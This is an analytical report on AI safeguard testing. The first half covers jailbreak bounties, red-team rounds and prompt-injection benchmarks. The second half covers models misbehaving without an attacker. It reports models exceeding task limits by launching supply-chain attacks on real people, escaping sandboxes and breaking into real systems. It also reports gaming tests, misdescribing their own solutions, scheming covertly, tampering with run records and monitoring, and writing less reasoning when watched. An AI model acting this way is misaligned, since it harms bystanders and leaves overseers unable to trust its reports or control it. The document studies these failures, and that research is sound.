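
*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports bounties on four versions of Anthropic's classifiers, including a rebuilt version of the first design. The researchers counted *high-risk vulnerabilities*, meaning attacks that got answers scoring at least half as high as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight questions.

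| Classifiers | Guarded model | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

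The last rate is 3.7 times lower than the first, but so few findings could produce that difference by luck. Suppose the first and last systems were equally weak. The last received 22% of the attempts on the two, so each of the 14 vulnerabilities had a 22% chance of turning up there. The probability that no more than one would do so is

$$0.778^{14} + 14 \times 0.222 \times 0.778^{13} \approx 0.15.$$

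A difference at least this large in the expected direction would therefore occur about 15% of the time without any improvement. One finding in 198,000 attempts is also compatible with a true rate as high as 24 per million, which is above the first system's measured rate. If Anthropic had doubled the attempts in the last campaign and found only one more vulnerability, that 15% probability would have fallen to about 5%.

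Pooling the three later systems gives somewhat stronger evidence of improvement. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and comparing them with the first system using the same test gives a probability of about 4.5%. But this is one of several comparisons someone could choose after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than a test planned in advance. The counts show no clear difference among the three later systems.

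The calculation also treats the findings as independent. If one participant turned a single idea into several successful attacks, the first system's 13 vulnerabilities are weaker evidence than 13 separate discoveries would be.

Other changes make the comparison even less reliable. Before testing the cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward to \$35,000 and gave participants the old questions and rubrics to practice on. It also paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that answered fewer questions. An attack that answers six questions counts as a high-risk vulnerability, so the new rewards gave people less reason to report some of the attacks in the table. The better practice material, on the other hand, may have helped them find more. The guarded model also changed, but the researchers believe this matters little because the classifiers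 provide most of the protection.

The number of universal jailbreaks also fell. Four attacks got the first system to answer all eight questions at the half-score threshold, and they took an average of 27 hours by the attackers' own estimates. The exchange classifier had one universal jailbreak, which took 100 hours. Participants in the last bounty found none in about 1,736 hours. The bounty on the cascade also produced none that matched an unguarded model's detail. Experts outside that bounty did find universal jailbreaks in the cascade with much effort and automated tools, so automated search has beaten a defense that had withstood the bounty's participants.

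Anthropic also points out that the one vulnerability in the last system took 30 hours to find, longer than the quickest discovery in any other system. This is weak evidence, because the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually be faster than a single discovery even if all are equally difficult.

### What a jailbreak costs in accuracy

An answer that gets past a classifier may still be wrong. *Constitutional Classifiers++* tested two attacks on GPQA Diamond's science questions. One cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32%, and the other cut it to 49%.

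Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The first attack therefore removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half.

Such losses compound when a task has many steps. Suppose a task has ten steps, each as hard as one of these questions, and every step must be right. The unimpaired model would get all ten right about 5% of the time, compared with about 0.08% under the milder attack and about 0.001% under the other. A non-expert would have trouble telling which answers were wrong.

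Sharma and colleagues made a similar calculation about missing detail. They assumed that an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and would otherwise get only partial information. As an illustration, they estimated that the classifiers might reduce the help available for long processes by several orders of magnitude. Both calculations assume that the steps are independent. An attacker who can check an answer, or ask again with a different jailbreak, would do better.

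There is also no reason to expect every jailbreak to reduce accuracy this much. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, reports that its universal jailbreaks get answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Campaigns that grade answers only on detail can miss a loss of accuracy, because a detailed answer may be wrong. A team can measure the loss by applying each successful jailbreak to harmless questions of similar difficulty and comparing the model's accuracy with its normal score.

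### OpenAI's rounds with the UK institute

In May 2025, UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened the prototype, and UK AISI attacked it again. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes this process, which is a manual version of the loop that Zhong and colleagues automated for verifiers. The two teams met about once a week until the release of GPT-5 in August.

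OpenAI gave the testers much more access than an ordinary attacker would have. They could use unreleased prototypes and models with some guardrails removed, read the reasoning of the models that monitored conversations, and switch off individual safeguards to test the rest. OpenAI also disabled its system for banning accounts.

The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some revealed gaps where harmful content could enter or leave the product without moderation, and OpenAI closed these gaps by changing the product's configuration. Others exposed errors in how OpenAI enforced its policies. OpenAI also improved its monitors using universal jailbreaks that the institute found by hand and with automated tools.

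Toward the end, the institute could still find universal attacks that got past the whole system. But finding them took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, because the attacker has to try many drafts and the safeguards catch the ones that fail. If bans were switched back on, monitoring would probably identify someone developing such an attack and eventually remove them from the platform. An attacker with many accounts, or one who can practice on a similar system elsewhere, might avoid this.

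OpenAI reports the institute's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger, but gives no success rates, hours per attack or number of flags. This account is therefore good evidence that the loop found and closed real weaknesses, but much weaker evidence of how quickly new ones were becoming rarer.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a different kind of weakness that July in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. Its testers found two software flaws that at first seemed impossible to exploit, but combining them with an attack that hijacks the agent worked about half the time. If the testers had judged each flaw separately, they might have recorded both as harmless. OpenAI fixed the weakness within one business day.

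### From ten minutes to seven hours

The time experts need to get past a system's safeguards is a simpler measure of progress. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts got past the first system's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes, using an attack that was already public. For the second system, they needed more than seven hours and a new attack. Both attacks were universal and worked about equally well.

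The roughly 40-fold increase comes from one test of each system, so the exact ratio means little. The testers were also specialists, and the institute expects a novice to take far longer. It is still a real improvement that a publicly known attack is no longer enough, but the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

Greater capability probably explains little of this improvement. In a public competition in which people attacked AI agents, models' GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their average resistance (R-squared of 0.097), which is the estimate cited earlier. The institute credits developers' effort instead.

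That correlation doesn't show that effort explains the other 90%, because the institute didn't measure effort. Comparing topics within a single model gives better evidence. Davies, who works on these tests at the institute, reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The model's capability was the same in both cases, but its developer had focused its safeguards on biological misuse. The topic may also explain part of the gap, since dangerous requests with few legitimate uses are easier to block without refusing honest users.

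The gap between companies was almost as large. The institute took about 30 minutes to jailbreak some recent models and about five hours to jailbreak others. Downloadable models were much easier to attack, because anyone with a copy can remove the trained refusals and switch off any classifiers. The developer also can't patch those copies.

Davies also warned that attackers had developed more sophisticated methods each time defenders made progress. A 2026 result suggests that this continued. The institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks.

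OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version, so the campaign does not show whether the patches worked.

### Claude Fable 5 and the disputed jailbreaks

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, after participants in an outside bounty had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak for its cyber safeguards. In another outside test, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-message requests, even when the testers used 30 public jailbreak techniques. But Anthropic said the UK institute had made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test.

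A thousand hours without a success is limited evidence. The public demonstration of 2025 produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If Fable 5 had a weakness equally hard to find, a 1,000-hour bounty would miss it about three times out of four.

Shortly after the release, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken the model. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that he posted screenshots of answers on topics including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that he had gotten around the model's own refusals but not the separate classifiers. It also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

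Amazon's method got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In response, the US government placed export controls on the model on June 12. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationalities, so it suspended access for everyone. It restored access on July 1, after adding the classifier that blocks the method.

Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was. In its tests, several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. So Anthropic classed the method as a minor jailbreak, which had entered the safety margin without unlocking the abilities the classifiers mainly guard. At the end of June, Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

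Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that the bug-bounty company 0DIN tested known jailbreaks and found 130 that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The suspension cut the Fable 5 test short, so 11 is a minimum. Such tests mainly show how well a developer has closed known attacks.

These results don't necessarily conflict. A model can have 11 working jailbreaks and no known universal one if each of the 11 unlocks only a few requests or gives answers of little use.

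### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

After the dispute, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating combines scores for four things:

- *Capability gain*: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- *Breadth*: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
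- *Ease of weaponization*: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the method into a working attack.
- *Discoverability*: how easily an attacker could obtain the method.

A jailbreak with no capability gain gets CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Otherwise the sum of the four scores sets a minimum level. Reviewers can raise the level, for example if no quick fix exists, but they can't lower it.

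The scale would make campaigns easier to compare, since one serious jailbreak can matter more than a hundred trivial ones. But it makes a jailbreak's severity depend on what other tools can do. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a severe software flaw made public in December 2021. If no other tool could have found the flaw then, the jailbreak would have been rated serious. Today every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would get CJS-0.

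A company's count of serious jailbreaks could therefore fall because competing models had improved, with no change to its own safeguards. Anyone using the scale to judge a patching campaign should rescore the old findings against today's tools before comparing them with new ones. Having someone other than the developer assign the scores would also help, because the developer benefits from a low rating.

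### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell nearly five-fold, from 41% to 8.5%.

The choice of prompts may exaggerate the difference. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that its fixed jailbreak tests use prompts from AI attackers told to get past GPT models, so low scores for the earlier models are expected. A test built from one model's failures tends to make the next model look more robust, even if the new one has just as many weaknesses of its own.

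OpenAI checked in two ways whether the improvement was more general. Half the prompts in each fixed test came from an attacker that had produced none of Astra's training data. OpenAI also tested Astra against held-out attackers that could read its replies and change their approach over several turns, and Astra did better than earlier models. The defense succeeds in that test only if it withstands every attempt in the attacker's budget, which is closer to the problem a real safeguard faces.

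All these tests left out the classifiers and other safeguards that protect Astra in normal use. The 8.5% therefore measures the model's own refusals, and the complete system should be harder to beat. OpenAI also reran the jailbreaks from earlier testing and ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers (*Safety overview*, 2026).

Fixed tests can stop being useful once models do well on them. OpenAI dropped two older tests of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to try to take over an AI agent, because recent models had nearly perfect scores. On a newer test, Astra withstood 99.79% of such attacks, up from 96.23%, so that test may soon need replacing too.

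Independent tests have not covered every recent release. Anthropic did not give the UK institute its 5.1 models before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The institute can still test a model after release, but the public will already have access before the developer can fix any flaws the institute finds.

### Which kind of convergence the campaigns reached

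The campaigns did not show that the exploits had run out. Attackers found universal jailbreaks in the 2025 demonstration, in several of Anthropic's later systems and in GPT-5.5. For Fable 5 and Anthropic's final classifier design, the bounties were too short to rule out more universal jailbreaks. Outranking doesn't apply to outside attackers.

The remaining possibility is that jailbreaks become too expensive for attackers, which is Anthropic's stated aim. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said it was probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, and it wanted to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale.

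Whether a jailbreak is affordable depends mostly on who is looking for it. At an assumed \$200 an hour for skilled labor, the institute's seven-hour attack would cost about \$1,400, which many criminals could pay. The only high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's final design took its finder 30 hours, or \$6,000, but the other participants spent about 1,700 hours without finding any. Someone who couldn't know in advance whether they would succeed would have to expect to spend closer to 1,736 hours, or nearly \$350,000.

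Labor costs alone would therefore stop many amateurs but few well-funded experts. Against experts, the safeguards depend on somebody noticing the failed attempts. Participants in the last bounty made about 114 attempts an hour, so an attacker working at that pace for 30 hours would make roughly 3,400. If the developer banned each account after 20 attempts, the attacker would need about 170 accounts.

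The campaigns therefore give reasonable evidence that jailbreaking a model on a few heavily defended topics takes too many resources for people with limited skill and no good way to replace banned accounts. They don't establish this for the topics on which the institute succeeded in 10 minutes, or for experts with automated tools.

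## Deciding whether the result carries over to capable models

The jailbreak campaigns measured how hard outsiders must work to make a model misbehave. Models also misbehave without an attacker, by faking results, exceeding the limits of a task or breaking out of a test environment. Developers patch this behavior mainly by training it away, and some kinds have become much rarer in recent tests. Whether that will hold for more capable models depends on how a model pursuing its own ends differs from an outside attacker.

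### The model compared with an outside attacker

| | Outside attacker | Model pursuing its own ends |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for failed attempts | The attacker, in time, money and banned accounts | Mostly the developer, who pays for the computing |
| Visibility of attempts | Blocked attempts can raise flags, but attackers can practice elsewhere | The developer can record every action but may not recognize a harmful one |
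| Telling a test from real use | The attacker knows which it is | The model has to guess and may guess wrong |
| Strength after the test | Grows when better tools appear | Grows when the developer adds time or tools, or trains a successor |
| Effect of a patch | Removes options but leaves the attacker's aim unchanged | Removes options, or through training may change the aim itself |

Rate limits and bans penalize an outside attacker for failed attempts. They have no good counterpart for a model, because its developer wants it to work all day and can't ban it without losing the product. In training, a failed attempt at cheating lowers the model's reward, and the training process adjusts the model's behavior in response. After release, a failed attempt might lead the developer to retrain or withdraw the model, but that prospect would restrain only a model that considered it and had a reason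 to avoid it.

Developers can see much more of what a model does than of what a criminal does. An attacker can practice on another company's system and arrive with a finished method, while a model usually makes its attempts in sessions that the developer can record. Somebody still has to recognize a bad action in the record. AISI, the UK institute whose jailbreak tests appear in the previous section, built a monitor to detect cheating in its own evaluations. It treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. In one case, AISI had accidentally made a cybersecurity test impossible to solve, and the model set off a security alert by running code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems.

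AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual way to monitor an AI agent, which is to have another agent review its actions and *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works. In the full study behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model could manage only six-minute problems.

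Astra also has more control over the reasoning it does write. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that Astra complied 60.9% of the time when researchers told it to change what it wrote in its reasoning, compared with 16.1% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can change its reasoning on request might also be able to leave a plan out of it.

Red-teamers and criminals know whether their attack is a test, but a model has to infer this from clues. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's belief, correct or not, that it is being tested. A model that recognizes a test may behave well only during the test. If it wrongly believes it is being tested, it may treat real people as part of the test.

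The second mistake seems to have happened in July 2026. During an AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (slipping malicious code into software that others rely on) against real people unconnected to the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A mistaken belief about the test therefore explains only part of the behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count such behavior as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

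Outside attackers improve when somebody releases a better tool. A deployed model doesn't retrain itself, but its developer may soon replace it with a more capable one, and good behavior may not carry over. In AISI's simulated tests, GPT-5.5 never completed a supply-chain attack outside the limits of its task, although it had fewer runs than the later models. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, Financial Express reports. The behavior became much rarer when the researchers told Astra that anything not listed was out of bounds, so loose instructions were part of the problem. But Astra's reasoning often showed that it recognized the limits and exceeded them anyway.

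### Training against covert actions

In 2025 OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, to reduce *scheming*, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. Because nobody can observe a secret aim directly, the researchers counted *covert actions*, cases in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task (OpenAI, *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, 2025).

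The patch was a short written specification that forbids covert actions and strategic deception. It requires the model to report violations, to treat doubtful cases as violations, and to refuse and raise the problem openly if it cannot comply. The researchers trained versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about these principles before acting. Because the principles name no particular trick, this was an attempt at a class patch, or even a cause patch if the training changed what the models were trying to do.

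Other researchers independently built different environments to check whether the training had only taught the models to pass familiar tests. Across 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, the rate of covert actions fell about 30-fold, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, though a few serious failures remained.

The training reduced deception much less, from 31.4% to 14.2%, in conversations that resembled ordinary use of ChatGPT, where a model might claim to have fixed a user's code when it had not. OpenAI measured deception differently in these conversations, so the two reductions are not directly comparable, and it does not fully understand why this one was smaller.

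Evaluation awareness may be one reason. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed thoughts about testing from a model's chain of thought, and rarer when they inserted such thoughts. The anti-scheming training had also made the models recognize tests more often, so part of the 30-fold reduction may have come from models recognizing the test, and that part would disappear in real use. Dropping this kind of training would not avoid the problem, because ordinary capability training also made models better at recognizing tests.

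This analysis depended on reasoning that the researchers could read and trust. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that penalizing a model for signs of cheating in its chain of thought can teach it to hide the signs while it continues to cheat.

### Fewer escapes from a weakened sandbox

A *sandbox* is an environment that limits what a program can reach. Anthropic deliberately weakened one and tested its models there in more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

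| Model | Used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The rate fell more than 12-fold from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 differ by only about four scenarios in 1,800, which could easily be luck.

Those figures measure how willing a model is to escape. AISI measured how well models can escape unnoticed by telling them to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped the weakest sandbox undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all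 the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

GPT-6 Astra also has a better behavior record but is harder to monitor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, it triggered about half as many serious flags as its predecessor, according to Financial Express. But Astra sometimes wrote much less reasoning when researchers told it that a monitor was reading, and some of its successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning at all. The drop in flags could come from better behavior, poorer detection or both.

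Measured rates of misbehavior also depend on the scenarios testers choose, so a single rate means little without a description of the temptations in them. Gray Swan, an AI security company, measured how often models cheat to get a higher score. It found rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a different set of scenarios and reports cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5.

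### How much a recognized test can hide

In 96% of runs in one AISI test, the pre-release Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share the same underlying model, voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their real-world behavior harder to predict, Help Net Security reports.

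Suppose a model recognizes a share $a$ of its tests. It misbehaves at rate $m_1$ in those and at rate $m_0$ in the rest. The testers then observe

$$r = a\,m_1 + (1-a)\,m_0.$$

In the worst case, the model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test, so $m_1 = 0$ and the rate in unrecognized situations is $r/(1-a)$. The table applies this to an observed rate of 3.1%.

| Share of tests the model recognizes | Highest possible rate when it does not |
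|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 6.2% |
| 75% | 12.4% |
| 90% | 31% |

AISI's 96% does not belong in this formula, because it comes from a different test and a model can consider a possibility without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic tried to measure whether models act on it. An AI investigator with access to the model's internal activity looked for cases where awareness of a test shaped a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

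peralice measured such an effect in a *honeypot*, a test that tempts a model to cheat. One version of the prompt began with an extra line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. That line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. For the older Fable 5.1, the rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls the results tentative.

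Fable 5.2 at first seemed almost completely honest on most of the honeypots. On closer reading, peralice found that in some runs the model had described its solution as using slightly different numbers from those in its code. It also cheated on a Terminal-Bench task that had a flawed verifier but wasn't designed as a honeypot. If a model learns to recognize honeypots, its score on them can improve much more than its behavior elsewhere.

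Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse than it would in real use. *Metagaming* means reasoning about the test or its scoring instead of the task. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* describes an OpenAI study in which models that metagamed more often were also more likely to follow warnings in real work than in similar test cases. A model may ignore warnings when it concludes that nothing is at stake. Researchers therefore have to measure the difference between test and real behavior for each model and kind of task, rather than assume that real behavior is worse.

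### An outside review of the evidence

Some evidence comes from accidents rather than planned tests. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet, and Claude broke into real systems. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, as is normal in such evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

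METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published a review of that assessment in October 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, summarized the review as questioning the method while affirming that the risk was low. METR's best guess agreed with Anthropic's rating, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

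METR's reason for agreeing matters more here than the rating. The conclusion might carry over to a more capable model if the risk is low because training has made the current model trustworthy, but not if it is low because the current model can't yet do much harm.

Anthropic acknowledges some of the same weaknesses. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognize tests more consistently, and understand more about how the company monitors them, than researchers believe. A model might *sandbag*, or deliberately underperform, to improve its chances of release or reduce how closely it is monitored. Anthropic is trying to make its tests more realistic, but says its tools for measuring evaluation awareness are imperfect.

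### Why the improvement might last

The nearest unblocked strategy argument assumes that a patch removes options without changing the goal that favored them. Training may also change the goal. Suppose three ways of cheating would gain a model 10, 8 and 6 points over honest work. A rule that subtracts 20 points from the two best methods leaves the third attractive. If training instead gives the model a general aversion that subtracts 12 points from any form of cheating, all three become worse than honest work, as does any other method that would gain less than 12 points, even one nobody has thought of. The anti-scheming results are consistent with this, because covert actions became rare in environments very different from those used in training.

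Developers can also test a model with an equally capable red-teamer, such as a copy of the model itself. The weak hackers in the verifier experiments lacked this advantage. Unlike with a human attacker, developers can run thousands of copies of the model, put it back into the same situation with one detail changed, and read its activations.

Using the newest model helps with this work. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that each new Claude model had left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox. Even so, Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1, Help Net Security reports. If newer models improve as much at finding misbehavior as at finding bugs, developers will get better at auditing models as the models improve.

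So far, developers and testers have been able to find and study serious failures. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own runs and weaken the monitoring of internal work, but their written reasoning revealed these attempts. METR found no evidence that the agents had successfully tampered with the reasoning itself, according to 凤凰网科技.

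The measured 12-fold drop in a model's willingness to escape would also more than offset a three-fold rise in its ability to escape unnoticed, if both figures held in real use. Greater capability does not seem to make frequent cheating unavoidable. On Gray Swan's tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time and GPT-6.2 Astra less than 1%. If failures continue to appear first in forms that people can see and correct, repeated correction could produce models that are reliable in untested situations.

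### Why it might not

A developer can train away only the misbehavior it detects. Suppose a model has 100 bad habits and the monitors can detect 90 of them. If training removes those 90, the model is much better than before, but the monitors will detect none of the ten that remain.

Training may also create hidden misbehavior, because it rewards anything that lowers the measured rate of cheating. A model can lower that rate by losing its tendency to cheat, or by cheating only when detection seems unlikely. OpenAI points out that these two outcomes look the same from the outside.

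Clean tests can distinguish the outcomes only if a model that conceals its misbehavior sometimes reveals it. The table starts from a 5% chance that training taught the model to conceal misbehavior and shows how far 1,000 clean, independent tests reduce that chance, assuming that a model that hadn't learned this would pass them all.

| How often a concealing model slips in a test | Chance of concealment after 1,000 clean tests |
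|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0002% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.5% |
| Never | 5% |

A thousand clean results practically rule out a concealing model that slips once in 100 tests, but they provide almost no evidence against one that slips once in 10,000. OpenAI expects stronger models to be better at scheming, and it has found that training for capability makes models better at recognizing tests. The tests could therefore stop detecting concealment just as models become able to do more harm with it. In the points example, a more capable model might also find a way of cheating worth 15 points, enough to overcome an aversion worth 12.

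Patching also works only if someone can respond after each failure. In the campaigns so far, people found the exploit, stopped the attempt and changed the system. A sufficiently capable model might disable its monitoring, copy itself to computers its developer doesn't control, or cause harm that no later patch could undo. The developer could not then use that failure as an example in the next round of training.

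For such a failure, the chance that it ever happens matters more than the average rate of misbehavior. Suppose a model would attempt it in one session out of ten million. In 100,000 realistic tests, the attempt would have only a 1% chance of appearing even once. In a billion real sessions, it would happen about 100 times.

Whether the result carries over depends largely on whether minor failures of the same kind would precede a catastrophic one. If a model that might someday disable its monitoring would first show the same tendency in minor ways, developers could correct the tendency while the stakes are low, and a drop in minor misbehavior would be good evidence that serious misbehavior had become less likely too. But a model that understood its situation might have reason to behave well until a serious attempt could succeed, and its good behavior when the stakes were low would then be very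 little evidence of how it would act later. The incidents so far fit the first, more hopeful possibility, since the models acted recklessly in plain view. They are weak evidence against the second, because a model waiting for a better opportunity would not have caused an incident.

### Observations that would separate the two

Researchers can measure several things that should differ depending on whether training removed a tendency or taught the model to conceal it.

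| Observation | If the tendency is gone | If the model conceals it |
|---|---|---|
| Make the same scenario look more or less like a test | The rate hardly changes | Misbehavior rises as the signs of a test disappear |
| Suppress the model's awareness of the test | The rate stays low | Misbehavior returns |
| Measure tests and real use in the same way | Both improve by a similar factor | Tests improve much more |
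| Search old records with a new detection method | It finds little | It finds misbehavior that earlier monitors missed |
| Give a more capable successor new temptations | The rate stays low | Misbehavior rises with capability |

cheema uses the term *evaluation invariance* for the degree to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is in a test. Invariance is different from good behavior. Fable 5.1 cheated in more than half of its runs with or without the extra line in peralice's experiment, so its measured rate was bad but probably trustworthy. Fable 5.2's rate was lower in both versions, but the difference between them makes it harder to predict how the model will behave elsewhere. A developer that wants to show lasting improvement needs to report both the rate and the size of this difference.

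The available evidence on suppressing awareness favors the skeptics. OpenAI's models took covert actions more often when researchers edited thoughts about testing out of their reasoning. Later models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so researchers would now need to repeat the experiment on the models' internal activations. They would also need to check that the suppression doesn't damage the model in other ways, since a damaged model might misbehave only because it is confused.

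Real use avoids the problem of unrealistic tests, but it includes few of the rare situations that matter most. OpenAI therefore combines fixed tests, monitoring of real work and AI agents that search for violations, РБК-Украина reports. What these agents find depends on their access and resources, and doesn't show how common a problem is. A developer could compare tests with real use by turning records of real sessions into tests and scoring both the same way. The 30-fold and two-fold reductions in the anti-scheming study can't settle the question because they came from different measurements.

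Old records are useful because a model cannot change its past behavior in response to a new detection method. After its cyber incidents, Anthropic scanned past transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is good evidence about one visible kind of failure. Concealment would be harder to find because nobody knows exactly what to look for.

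Comparing a model with its successor is fair only if the developer uses the same training methods and adds no patches for the particular temptations in the test. AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks show the rising pattern across three OpenAI models, while Anthropic's sandbox figures show the opposite. Neither comparison isolates the effect of capability, because the developers also changed other parts of the training.

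A team can also test its auditors by training some models to hide a known fault, mixing them with ordinary ones, and asking auditors who don't know which is which to find the fault. If the auditors find 80% of the planted faults, a clean audit reduces a 5% chance of a hidden fault to about 1%. The reduction is smaller if faults that arise naturally in training are harder to find than the planted ones.
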